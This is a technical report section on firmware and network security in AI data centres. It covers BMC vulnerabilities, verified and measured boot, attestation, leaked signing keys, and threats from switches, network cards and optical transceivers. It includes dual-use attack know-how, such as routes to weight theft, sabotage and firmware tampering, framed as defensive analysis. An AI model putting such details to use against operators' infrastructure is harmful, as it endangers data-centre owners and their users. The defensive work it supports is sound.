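Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls the AMI flaw the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue. Attackers had already exploited others, and Moore's history includes attacks through an HPE controller flaw and a ransomware campaign in 2017 and 2018. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims in the AMI case. Its listing is good evidence that someone was attacking BMCs, but it does not show that an AI data centre was among the targets.

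### Supermicro, NVIDIA and Cisco

A patch does not always fully fix a vulnerability. NVIDIA's researchers found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMC checked whether new firmware was genuine, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Binarly examined the fix and found other ways around the check. The Ars Technica report *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* attributes one of the resulting vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-7937, to the incomplete fix. An operator who installed the January update promptly could still have had a controller that accepted malicious firmware.

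NVIDIA has also had to fix BMC flaws in its own AI servers, going back at least to the DGX A100, launched in 2020. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a further update for its DGX and HGX systems, covering both the BMC and the HMC, a second controller that manages the GPU board.

In 2026 Cisco reported a flaw in its server controllers that would let someone without a login change any user's password, including an administrator's. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*. In June Supermicro disclosed a flaw, found by the security team at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, that affects 23 motherboards. Exploiting it requires administrator rights, so it scored lower, at 7.2. But Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* says it could lead to "permanent compromise of the controller", which an operator could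 not undo by changing a stolen password. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

### A survey of the whole field

Moore's company, runZero, carried out the largest study of BMCs in 2026. It collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, converted the code into a readable form and ran parts of it in simulation. The researchers also tested some attacks on nine physical servers. Large language models did much of the work, processing 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a month. The project produced 123 confirmed findings and 396 failed experiments.

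In August, Kerner (2026) reported in *Out of band, out of mind* that most of the flaws were still unpatched. The use of AI matters because it makes obscure firmware easier to examine, and attackers have similar tools.

Moore's team also scanned the public internet and identified 83,659 BMCs, after excluding 27,796 probable decoys. Of these, 24,129 would give an unauthenticated stranger a scrambled form of a password, which the stranger could try to crack offline. The IPMI standard requires this behaviour, and researchers have known about the weakness since 2013.

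Press reports of this figure differ, and the lower number is almost certainly right. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* puts it as high as 75,000, but only 40,634 devices in Moore's scan responded to IPMI at all. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that separate research by the company Lava found 36,872 exposed interfaces, two thirds of which (about 24,600) had the same weakness.

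Results from inside company networks are more relevant to a data centre that keeps its BMCs off the internet. TechSpot reported that nearly 29 per cent of 126,761 internal BMCs had at least one critical vulnerability. The sample came from the ordinary corporate networks of customers of runZero, which sells tools for finding such devices. Large AI operators may do better, but Kerner reported that some exposed devices had a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

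### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server. It would have 12,500 servers and at least 12,500 BMCs. If it used the NVIDIA racks described earlier, which have 27 BMCs in their trays for every 72 GPUs, it would have 37,500 BMCs. The company could run one firmware image on every BMC, or buy equal numbers of servers with each of four different images.

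For illustration, assume that each of the four images independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious, exploitable flaw in a given year.

| | One image | Four independent images |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs running each image | 12,500 | 3,125 |
| Accelerators exposed by one flaw | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Chance that at least some BMCs are exposed | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that all BMCs are exposed | 10% | 0.01% |
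| Average number of BMCs exposed per year | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Using four firmware images instead of one makes a complete loss very unlikely, but it makes a partial loss more than three times as likely. Four images are therefore much better protection against someone shutting down the whole site, but they may be worse against theft of a model's weights, because a thief might need only one server that holds a full copy. They also offer less protection to a single training run that uses every server, since losing a quarter of the servers would probably stop it.

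The assumption that the four images are independent is also optimistic. If three of them contain the same AMI code, one flaw in that code exposes 9,375 BMCs. The company would be testing and installing four sets of updates for much less protection than the table suggests. It should find out who wrote the firmware before paying for variety.

### Isolation and its limits

A supplier warned Cloudflare, an internet services company with servers in more than 270 cities, of critical vulnerabilities in BMC firmware it was using, including on a server made by Quanta. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, the company's own account, Chamorro and Weekly say that only some of its firmware versions were vulnerable. Cloudflare tested Quanta's patch, installed it on the affected BMCs and checked with its other manufacturers.

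The company already had other protections. Each data centre has its own out-of-band network, closed to the outside world, and staff enter it through intermediate machines that check their identity. Cloudflare also restricts which programs on a server can contact the BMC, a sensible precaution because Pantsdown could be exploited from the server.

A separate network is probably the most useful defence because it keeps most outsiders from reaching the BMC, but it can fail through simple mistakes. Kerner reports that if a server with a shared port loses its settings, the BMC can obtain a new address on whichever network the cable connects to.

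A separate network also does little to stop an intruder who is already inside the server, though it still blocks an attacker who has no foothold on any server. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* overstates this weakness when it says that "network segmentation means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus". The weakness is why Moore recommends disabling the command channel between the operating system and the BMC where possible.

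If all 12,500 BMCs in the example share one management network, an intruder can use one BMC to attack the others. Moore therefore advises operators to give each BMC its own virtual network where the layout allows. Central management tools still need a route to every BMC, so those tools and the accounts that control them need strong protection too.

### Passwords, patches and logs

Cloudflare disables the default accounts on its BMCs and regularly changes the passwords on any permanent ones. Giving every BMC a different password stops one stolen password from opening the rest, but unique passwords set at the factory may still be too weak. Expert Insights reports that Lava recovered such passwords on modern Supermicro and HPE equipment in an hour or less. Some of HPE's older passwords consist of only eight digits, so there are 100 million possibilities, and Moore says one GPU can try them all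 in seconds.

Keeping firmware current does not solve this. Moore found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords, and 269 of them were running the final firmware release for their generation. He recommends long passwords, a different username on each device, and turning IPMI off in favour of Redfish. Redfish avoids the weakness in IPMI's login but has other flaws, including the AMI one that attackers used, which bypasses the login and so works even when the password is strong.

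Patching 12,500 BMCs takes about 17 hours if each update takes 20 minutes and staff can safely run 250 at once. If one update in a hundred fails, 125 servers need individual attention. An operator may reasonably try a new release on a small group first, even though this leaves the rest exposed for longer. The server maker's delay in releasing the update adds to the time exposed. Signed firmware helps only if the BMC checks the signature properly.

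Cloudflare also logs BMC logins, restarts and firmware changes, and said it found no malicious activity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an intruder with full control of a BMC might be able to alter what it records. Promptly copying log entries to another system at least preserves those from before the intrusion, and monitoring the management network from outside provides a second source of evidence.

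### OpenBMC

After the incident, Cloudflare said it was moving to OpenBMC, expecting faster security fixes and finer control over credentials. An operator can inspect OpenBMC's code, remove functions it does not need and build its own version. The operator therefore takes over much of the firmware vendor's role and no longer has to wait for a server maker to pass on a fix.

Open code is not necessarily safe. In 2021, Google researchers found a flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI software with a severity score of 10.0. In September 2026, runZero disclosed more critical flaws in the same area that allowed attackers to bypass the login and gain extra rights, according to the company post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). IBM fixed a separate flaw in its version that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators (IBM, *Security Bulletin*).

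Vendors also share code through OpenBMC. TechSpot lists OpenBMC-derived systems from NVIDIA and the Chinese company H3C among those affected by runZero's findings. A company that builds its own firmware can apply a fix as soon as one is available, but it needs engineers who follow the project and test each change. A company that buys OpenBMC inside a finished server still depends on the server maker for updates, much as it would with MegaRAC.

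## How firmware is verified, and what verification cannot show

An operator with thousands of BMCs cannot remove each one to read its flash chip, so it relies on the equipment to check its own code during start-up and report the result. These checks work well against an intruder who alters firmware without the maker's signing key, but they are much weaker against bad firmware that the maker released.

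### Signature checks from power-on

Every piece of code needs earlier code to check it, except the root of trust, where the chain begins. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) explains that people have to trust this component because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The guidelines, which NIST finalised in 2018 as Special Publication 800-193, recommend that makers either make the root of trust unchangeable or verify every change to it. Unchangeable code is hard to tamper with, but the maker cannot repair a mistake in it.

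The check uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data of any length. With a good hash function, changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. To release firmware, the vendor calculates its hash and signs that hash with a private key. In secure boot, the device recalculates the hash from the firmware it has received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the firmware, the check fails and the device does not run it.

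Intel's version, Boot Guard, starts from a hash of the server maker's public key, which the maker burns permanently into fuses in the chipset. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe the parts, which work in this order:

1. The processor runs a small module that carries Intel's signature.
2. The module checks the server maker's key manifest against the hash in the fuses.
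3. The key manifest contains the hash of another key, which the module uses to check the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains the hash of the first block of UEFI. If the block matches, the processor runs it.

UEFI then loads the rest of itself and runs its own check, UEFI Secure Boot, on the program that loads the operating system. Secure Boot checks that program against a list of trusted keys and a list of forbidden software.

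If an intruder writes altered firmware to the flash chip, or an altered loader to the disk, it will fail these checks unless the intruder also has a key. The checks do not stop an intruder who breaks into genuine firmware while it is running, as attackers did using the AMI login flaw.

### Measured boot

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Before each stage starts the next one, it calculates the next one's hash and sends it to a register in a protected chip, such as a trusted platform module. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it by this rule:

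*new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next component)*

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit results, but a toy function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose each component is a four-digit number, and the hash of any number is its remainder after division by 97, written with two digits. Joining two numbers means writing one after the other, so joining 70 and 52 gives 7052. The register starts at 00.

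| Stage | Genuine components | Register | One altered component | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234, hash 70 | hash(0070) = 70 | 1234, hash 70 | hash(0070) = 70 |
| 2 | 5678, hash 52 | hash(7052) = 68 | **5679, hash 53** | hash(7053) = **69** |
| 3 | 9040, hash 19 | hash(6819) = 29 | 9040, hash 19 | hash(6919) = **32** |

The altered second stage changes the register's final value from 29 to 32, even though the third stage is genuine. Loading the genuine second and third stages in reverse order would also change the final value, to 60.

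The altered stage cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded, because stage 1 recorded it before running the stage. Once running, the altered stage could send the register a false hash for stage 3. With the toy function, a false hash of 16 would bring the final value back to 29. With SHA-256, finding a suitable false hash would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

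This procedure does not stop the server from starting, so a machine with the wrong final value runs normally until somebody checks the value and acts on it. The first measurement also depends on code that has not itself been measured, so a maliciously designed root of trust could record whatever its designer wanted.

### The signed report and the reference values

In attestation, a device reports its measurements to the operator's checking system, called the verifier. The verifier first sends the device a new random number. The device signs that number together with its measurements, using a private key that should never leave the device. The verifier then checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. An intruder cannot replay a good report recorded earlier, because it contains a different random number.

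The verifier next compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects from approved firmware. The manufacturer usually supplies these values. OpenPRoT, an open specification for root-of-trust firmware, adopts a draft internet standard called CoRIM for recording them, and NVIDIA (2025) uses the same format to share values for its network devices.

Keeping the list of reference values up to date takes work, because every legitimate update changes the measurements. An operator of the GB300 racks described earlier would have needed new values for every release, and separate ones for each make of power shelf. Many mismatches will therefore come from an incomplete list. If staff get used to approving these, they may also approve one caused by a real intrusion.

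The measurements can also be too coarse to explain a mismatch. BMC firmware still ships as one large signed image, according to the open-hardware organisation CHIPS Alliance (2026). A different hash therefore does not show which of the many programs inside the image has changed.

A matching report is good evidence that the device loaded approved firmware. It is weaker evidence about the device's condition an hour later, since an attack that changes only working memory does not alter the start-up measurements.

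### Protection, detection and recovery

A server contains tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, by Regenscheid's estimate, and the NIST guidelines apply to each of them. They have three aims:

- **Protection** keeps firmware and important settings from unauthorised change, mainly by accepting only updates with a valid signature and closing every other route to the flash chip.
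- **Detection** finds firmware or settings that have changed anyway.
- **Recovery** restores them to a good state.

Regenscheid calls a platform "protected" if all its critical devices meet the guidelines on protection, "recoverable" if they can all detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if they all do both. Critical devices are those the platform needs in order to start and work fully. A server with an excellent BMC can therefore fail to qualify as resilient because one critical controller has no backup.

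Settings are harder to protect than code because the operating system legitimately needs to change some of them. An intruder can use the same route to make harmful changes that are correctly formatted. Firmware can require an administrator's authorisation for the most sensitive changes, but that offers little protection once the intruder controls the administrator's account.

Recovery matters most after sabotage, and it does nothing about model weights that an intruder has already copied. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* says the company's servers hold two backup images for recovering the BMC, the system firmware and the programmable logic. If an attacker wiped the firmware on 12,500 servers, automatic recovery could restart them without a technician visiting each one. But overwriting the bad firmware can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, so Regenscheid recommends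 keeping a copy of it where practical.

### Rollback to older firmware

An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. If an operator installs the fix for the AMI login flaw, and an intruder who has gained permission to update firmware then reinstalls the previous version, the signature check accepts it and the flaw returns.

Rollback protection prevents this by comparing version numbers. The device stores the lowest version it will accept and rejects anything older, even if its signature is valid. Supermicro's BMCs check such a number before installing an update.

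Honest operators also sometimes need to reinstall an older version, for example when a new release makes servers hang. Regenscheid suggests that a device could allow this only if somebody is physically present, and says a remote console does not count as presence. Requiring presence is reasonable for one server but slow for thousands. Operators can reduce the problem by raising the minimum version only after a release has passed its trial on a small group of servers.

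Automatic recovery needs the same care, because if the backup image contains the flaw the intruder used, restoring it lets the intruder attack the server again. Attestation gives some further protection, because the operator can remove the old version's hash from the list of approved values.

### Accelerators, network cards and drives

A server's main processor often cannot read the firmware inside a GPU, network card or drive, so it has to request information about it from the device. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard protocol for these requests, defined in the *SPDM Specification*, which the industry body DMTF maintains. The two sides first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The device then presents its certificates and signs a random challenge to prove its identity, and it can report measurements of its firmware and settings. The two sides can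 also set up an encrypted connection for later traffic.

This addresses the unauthenticated replies that Moore found on the management bus. A counterfeit card without a valid private key would fail the challenge, but a genuine card with altered firmware might pass, so the operator also needs the measurements. In one certificate arrangement that DMTF describes, the device derives some of its keys partly from the hash of its firmware, so changing the firmware also changes those keys.

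The specification makes signing the measurements optional, and without a signature a compromised part along the route could change them. DMTF also does not prescribe how an operator should respond to a bad result.

SPDM is well established as a standard, and ISO/IEC published it as an international one in February 2026 under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Equipment lags behind the specification. In December 2025, NVIDIA's network devices supported signed measurements through SPDM 1.1, a version from 2020. The newest version at that time, 1.4, added signatures designed to resist quantum computers, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). These signatures matter for hardware with permanent keys, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an older type of private key from the public one.

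SPDM carries the report, but a component inside the device has to take the measurements. Caliptra is a free, open design for that component. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022, and chip companies can build it into processors, GPUs and drives. According to the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), the original version provided identity and measurement, while version 2.1 is a complete root of trust that also supports recovery. The whole block needs about 1.64 million logic gates, which is very small compared with the billions of transistors in a modern accelerator.

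The design is public, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it, and specialist firms have checked parts of it mathematically. A buyer still has to trust that the factory built the published design and connected it properly to the rest of the chip.

There is little specific evidence on how widely chip companies use Caliptra in 2026. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without giving numbers, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says cloud companies are increasingly embedding it. Development is active, since engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were due to speak at sessions related to the project in October 2026, and version 2.2 was on the programme. An operator buying an accelerator should still ask the maker which root of trust it contains.

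### Independent firmware reviews

Attestation identifies the firmware, but somebody has to examine that firmware to learn whether it is secure. The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which companies share data-centre hardware designs, launched a review scheme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process. An approved security firm first uses the vendor's internal documents to study how somebody might attack the product. It then reviews the product at up to three levels: flaws in individual components, the way components interact, and resistance to physical attack. In one recent physical test, reviewers tried to make a chip skip its firmware check by disturbing it electrically, and soon showed that the attack was plausible.

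The vendor fixes what it can, the reviewers test again, and a short report goes on a public website if the vendor requests it. The review does not give a pass or fail result. The vendor's control over publication is a weakness because a vendor can withhold findings it dislikes, though it then cannot claim OCP's endorsement. A missing report could mean bad results, an unfinished review or no review at all.

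A published report covers one firmware version on one product, so the next release needs another review. The report is also useful only if the shipped firmware was built from the source code that the reviewers read.

According to Microsoft, AMD was among the first companies to try publishing a short report, for its MI300X accelerators. Microsoft has since given some vendors a stronger reason to take part. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* says companies that want Microsoft to sign their UEFI software must have an audit at least every 12 months. IOActive sells these reviews, as does NCC Group, which published the guide by Kondziela and colleagues.

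OCP added a list of security requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the list requires rollback protection and quantum-resistant signatures on production firmware, and names Caliptra as the preferred root of trust. The list also calls for measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later. In August, CHIPS Alliance was still describing features it expected in SPDM 1.5, so this item looks more like a target for future products than a test buyers could apply to equipment on sale.

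### A valid signature on bad firmware

Regenscheid calls an update authentic if the device can verify its source and integrity. A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key approved these exact bytes, but it does not show what the code does. The vendor may still be dishonest or careless, or may be acting under a government's orders.

Carelessness is the easiest of these to document. Firmware with the AMI login flaw was released through the normal process, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted it.

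If a government ordered a firmware vendor to add a hidden function, the change would be much harder to detect. The vendor would build the release, sign it with the usual key and publish new reference values. Every server would accept the update, and every attestation report would match the published values. The table shows how three of the checks perform against this and other attacks.

| Attack | Signature check | Rollback check | Comparison with reference values |
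|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware, no signing key | Stops it | Not needed | Detects it |
| Genuine old release with a flaw | Accepts it | Stops it | Detects it if the operator has withdrawn the old value |
| Altered firmware with a stolen key | Accepts it | Accepts a high enough version number | Detects it if an unaffected part takes the measurement |
| Malicious release from the vendor | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it if the vendor supplies the values |
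| Break-in to running firmware | No effect | No effect | Usually finds nothing |
| Hidden circuit in a chip | No effect | No effect | Usually finds nothing |

Requiring the owner's approval for updates helps protect against a malicious release. Regenscheid distinguishes authentic firmware, which the manufacturer vouches for, from an authorised update, which the owner permits. Caliptra 2.1 supports firmware endorsed by the owner, so the owner's endorsement can be required as well as the vendor's signature. The owner can then examine a release or wait for a review before approving it, but both could miss a well-hidden function.

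A public log could expose an attack aimed at a single customer. At the October 2026 OCP summit, speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense were due to propose listing each piece of a firmware image in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. A vendor that prepared a special version for one customer would have to either list it where others could see it or leave it out and fail the customer's check. The log would be much less useful against a hidden function that the vendor sent to every customer, because all the copies would match.

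### Stolen keys and test keys

In 2023 a ransomware group published files from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including private signing keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Anyone with the right key could sign altered firmware that an affected machine would accept as genuine. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code there.

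Replacing a stolen key is difficult because the fuses that hold its hash are permanent. Binarly (2025) found firmware that still relied on Boot Guard keys leaked two years earlier. A manufacturer can plan for theft by building in a way to change keys, but Regenscheid warns that a changeable key store gives attackers another target.

Companies disagree about which products the leaked keys affect. Supermicro said in May 2023 that its products were not affected, citing how it generates and uses keys. Two months later, Binarly listed Supermicro among the manufacturers affected by the MSI leak. It also reported finding Supermicro and Intel devices that used a Boot Guard key leaked in 2022. Intel had told ServeTheHome that system manufacturers generate these keys themselves (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023), but Binarly thought that two manufacturers sharing one key suggested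 Intel might be generating keys for them. An operator with servers from this period should ask whether its exact models are affected.

Some manufacturers have secured products with keys meant only for testing. In 2024 Binarly found that hundreds of products used an AMI test key as the master key for UEFI Secure Boot. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Its private half had been public on GitHub for about six months in 2023, after another company's files leaked.

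Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found test keys of this kind in 10 per cent of them. A similar share of the images that users sent to Binarly's free checking service were affected, 1,380 out of 13,125. By October 2025 the researchers were finding almost no new cases, apparently because of the publicity, although a server that nobody has updated may still have the old key.

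Revoking trust in a flawed program can also go wrong. UEFI Secure Boot blocks such programs with a list of forbidden software. In July 2024 Microsoft added entries that blocked a known Secure Boot bypass, but the UEFI Forum's list, which other systems used, lacked them for about six months. The delay is a particular concern for AI servers because most run Linux.

### Parts that nobody measures

A report covers only what the designer chose to measure. If it includes the system firmware and the BMC but leaves out the power supplies, hostile firmware in a power supply will not change the report.

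Verification can miss malicious data in the same way. LogoFAIL, a set of flaws that Binarly's researchers made public in 2023, was in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo during start-up. Supermicro confirmed that the flaws affected several of its server families and said it knew of no malicious use. Some computers keep the logo outside the signed part of the firmware so that customers can replace it. On such a machine, an intruder could supply a malformed image that took control of the genuine, signed code reading it. Measuring the code alone would still give the expected value. The remedy is to measure everything that early start-up code reads, or to limit what it reads.

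### Flaws in the verifier

The code that performs the check can also contain errors. NVIDIA's researchers and Binarly found such errors in Supermicro's BMCs, and AMD had a similar problem in its processors.

AMD processors accept updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out each operation, only after checking a signature. Google researchers noticed that the check on an old Zen 1 processor relied on an example key from a public NIST document. AMD had kept using this key until at least the Zen 4 generation. The researchers could use it to create updates that the processors accepted as genuine, without stealing AMD's private signing key.

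They could change how the processor carried out any instruction. In one demonstration, they made the random-number instruction always return 4, which would break any encryption that relied on it. Matrosov and Pagani describe such a change as very difficult to detect. An attacker would need administrator rights to load the microcode and would have to reload it whenever the processor lost power.

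## Switches, network cards and optical transceivers

A server that has passed every firmware check still sends its data through network cards, switches and optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light. In 2026 transceivers got most of the political attention because Chinese companies make most of them, but an intruder would usually gain much more from compromising a switch or a network card.

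### What crosses a training network

During training, thousands of accelerators each calculate part of a result and exchange their parts. None can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow link can delay the whole job.

The exchanged data can include the model's weights. In one common arrangement, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices over the network at every step. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which an 800-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 20 seconds. A BMC's port would take hours. The storage network is an easier target for a thief because it carries checkpoints, the complete copies of the model that operators save in case a run fails.

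### Switches

A switch contains a switch chip, which reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out of the right port. The largest chips handle about 100 terabits a second. A much smaller, ordinary processor beside the chip runs the switch's operating system and controls where the chip sends packets. This processor is far too slow to handle the traffic itself, but an intruder who controls it can give the chip new instructions.

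Administrators diagnose faults with port mirroring, an ordinary switch command that sends a duplicate of one port's traffic to another port. An intruder could use the same command to copy traffic, but would need a machine on the second port to receive it and a way to get the data out of the building. Copying a busy 800-gigabit link also produces another 800 gigabits a second of traffic, which the switch's counters would show. Changing the forwarding tables to send packets through a machine the intruder controls has much the same drawbacks.

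Altering a packet's contents is harder, since most switch chips edit only the addresses. An important exception in AI clusters is NVIDIA's SHARP feature, which saves time by having switches add up the accelerators' results along the way. A compromised switch with this feature could send back slightly wrong sums, and the usual checksums would not detect them because the switch calculates a new checksum for each result.

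An intruder's easiest attack is to disrupt a job, either by turning off ports to stop it or by dropping an occasional packet to slow it severely. If 100,000 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, every idle hour costs $200,000.

Attackers already value this kind of equipment. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory, describes intruders who modified routers to keep long-term access to telecoms and other large networks, though it is not about AI clusters.

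### Network cards

The network cards in a training cluster use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server's card read or write another server's memory without involving the main processor. This is fast because it skips the software that would normally check each request. The card relies instead on a key in the packet that grants access to a region of memory.

Researchers at ETH Zurich tested this protection in 2021 and found it weak. In laboratory attacks that needed no hostile firmware in the network card, they injected packets into other machines' RDMA connections and gained unauthorised access to memory. Packets travelled unencrypted, so an attacker on the path could read the keys, and on some cards the keys were also predictable.

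A card with hostile firmware would be worse, because it could copy or change data before anything else on the network could protect it. Servers can use a unit in the processor, called an IOMMU, to limit which parts of memory a card can access, but the card must be able to read whatever it has to send. Some cards, such as the BlueField-4 described earlier, also run their own operating system and keep different customers' traffic apart. An intruder in such a card might remove that separation.

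| Device | Data within reach | Copying or rerouting | Altering | Halting a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Unencrypted traffic of many servers | Easy to order, harder to hide | Limited, unless it adds up results | Easy, for many servers at once |
| Network card | Everything it sends or receives | Possible | Possible | Easy, for its own server |
| Optical transceiver | The signal on one link | Very difficult | Random errors are easy, chosen changes very difficult | Easy, for its own link |

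A failure in one card or transceiver can still stop a job that spans the cluster, at least until the software restarts it on spare equipment. The checks from the previous section apply to switches and network cards, since both can verify signed firmware and many can report what they are running.

### Encrypting the links

Encryption reduces how much an operator has to trust each device, but how much it helps depends on where the data is encrypted and decrypted. MACsec, a standard for Ethernet networks, encrypts traffic between two neighbouring devices. Each switch decrypts what it receives and encrypts it again for the next link, so the switch can still read everything. Other methods, such as IPsec and Google's PSP, can encrypt from one network card to another, leaving only addresses readable on the way. A program can also encrypt data before it reaches the card.

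| Where encryption happens | Can a fibre tap read the data? | Can a transceiver? | Can a switch? | Can a network card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Between neighbouring devices | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From card to card | No | No | No | Yes |
| In the server, before the card | No | No | No | No |

This table applies when the switch or card encrypts the data before it enters the transceiver. Some equipment encrypts inside the optical module instead, so the module holds the keys.

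Authenticated encryption also exposes tampering. If a transceiver changes an encrypted packet, the packet fails the receiver's check and the receiver discards it. The intruder can still cause delay but cannot choose what the accelerators receive. Encryption does not help against a device that stops working, and the timing and size of messages remain visible.

If one processor core can encrypt 5 gigabytes a second, encrypting traffic in software would take 20 cores for a single 800-gigabit port and 160 for a server with eight such ports. That would be very expensive, so operators need dedicated circuits in the card or switch, which typically add well under a microsecond of delay at each device. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to a packet. That is less than 1 per cent of the 4-kilobyte packets typical of training traffic, but half the size of the smallest Ethernet packet.

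Card-to-card encryption is also incompatible with SHARP, because switches cannot add up encrypted numbers, so the operator loses some speed. Every link or connection needs keys, and a fault in the system that renews them could interrupt training as effectively as an attack. For an operator worried mainly about transceivers, encryption between neighbouring devices is probably the best choice, since it makes the data unreadable to the module but still lets the switches process it.

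### Inside a transceiver

A pluggable transceiver is about the size of a finger and fits into a slot in a switch or network card. Some of its parts could be much more useful to an intruder than others.

| Part | Job | Access to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers and modulators | Turn the outgoing signal into light | Carry it, with no logic |
| Light detectors and amplifiers | Turn incoming light into an electrical signal | Carry it, with no logic |
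| Digital signal processor (DSP) | Cleans up and re-times the signal in both directions | All of it |
| Microcontroller | Sets laser power, monitors temperature and answers the switch | Normally none |
| Memory | Holds firmware, calibration settings and the module's identity | None |
| Management interface | Connects the microcontroller to the switch | None |

Some newer modules leave out the DSP to save power and rely on the one in the switch. They still have a microcontroller.

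The management interface runs over two slow wires and follows a standard called CMIS. The switch starts every exchange, and the module can only reply or raise an alert. Through this interface the switch reads the module's temperature and serial number, turns its laser on or off, and can load new firmware while the module stays in its slot. CMIS leaves the format of the firmware file to the maker, so a buyer has to ask whether each module checks a signature before accepting an update. If it does not, an intruder who controls a switch could load altered firmware into every such module plugged into it, and that firmware would remain even after the switch's software was reinstalled.

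The identity stored in memory is weak evidence of origin. Resellers routinely rewrite it so that one company's switch will accept another company's module.

### What a hostile transceiver could do

*Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (Real Clear Defense, 2026), by Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, makes the strongest case against Chinese modules. It warns that manufacturers could program kill switches into the firmware to shut down data centres, or use the firmware to introduce malicious code into AI training systems. It cites no test or incident for either claim, and one threat is much more likely than the other.

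A kill switch in an optical transceiver is plausible because the module's microcontroller already controls the laser, so a few lines of hostile code could turn it off. Making thousands of modules fail at the same moment is a little harder. A module usually doesn't know the date, and a trigger based on hours of operation would make modules installed in different months fail in different months. An attack on a whole site would need a common signal, perhaps a command from a compromised switch or a traffic pattern that the DSP could recognise.

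A module could also corrupt data by weakening its own signal. Errors occur constantly on links at these speeds and are corrected automatically, so a small increase would appear only in the error counters. A larger increase would overwhelm the correction, and the receiver would discard the damaged packets, slowing the job without making its results wrong. The fault would also look like normal wear. Meta counted 35 unexpected interruptions from faulty switches and cables in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and did not suggest that sabotage caused them.

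Inserting chosen code or false numbers would be harder, because the module would have to find the right packet in a stream of 100 gigabytes a second, change it, and recalculate both the checksum and the error-correction data. The microcontroller is far too slow, so the DSP would have to do it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026), the leading Chinese makers buy their DSPs from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. A dishonest module maker would therefore have to subvert an American chip or add a chip of its own, which an X-ray inspection might reveal.

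The management link is a more promising route for an attacker. A module could respond to the switch's routine queries with malformed data that exploits a bug in the switch's software, much like the attack through a server's management bus that Moore described. If this succeeded, the intruder would control the switch and have all the powers described above. The attack requires a suitable bug, and an operator can reduce the risk by keeping the switch's software current and limiting the privileges of the program that reads the modules.

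An attacker is unlikely to steal data using a transceiver alone. A module with a megabyte of spare memory could hold only ten microseconds of traffic from an 800-gigabit link. The management wires carry about a million bits a second at most, roughly 1/800,000 of what the fibre carries. The module has no network address, and its light goes only to the module at the other end. To send data beyond that module, it would have to insert its own packets and get them out through an isolated network. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* also describes extracting data this way as "not very easy".

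An optical transceiver could in principle copy the traffic passing through it. The test-equipment company JDSU once sold a one-gigabit transceiver that picked out packets and forwarded copies to an analyser, using a chip designed for the purpose. An 800-gigabit version would have to work 800 times as fast within the same tight limits on heat and space. On a fibre between buildings, a module might also hide a slow signal in its light for an accomplice tapping the fibre, but if the traffic were unencrypted, the accomplice would have little need for that signal because the tap would already expose the traffic.

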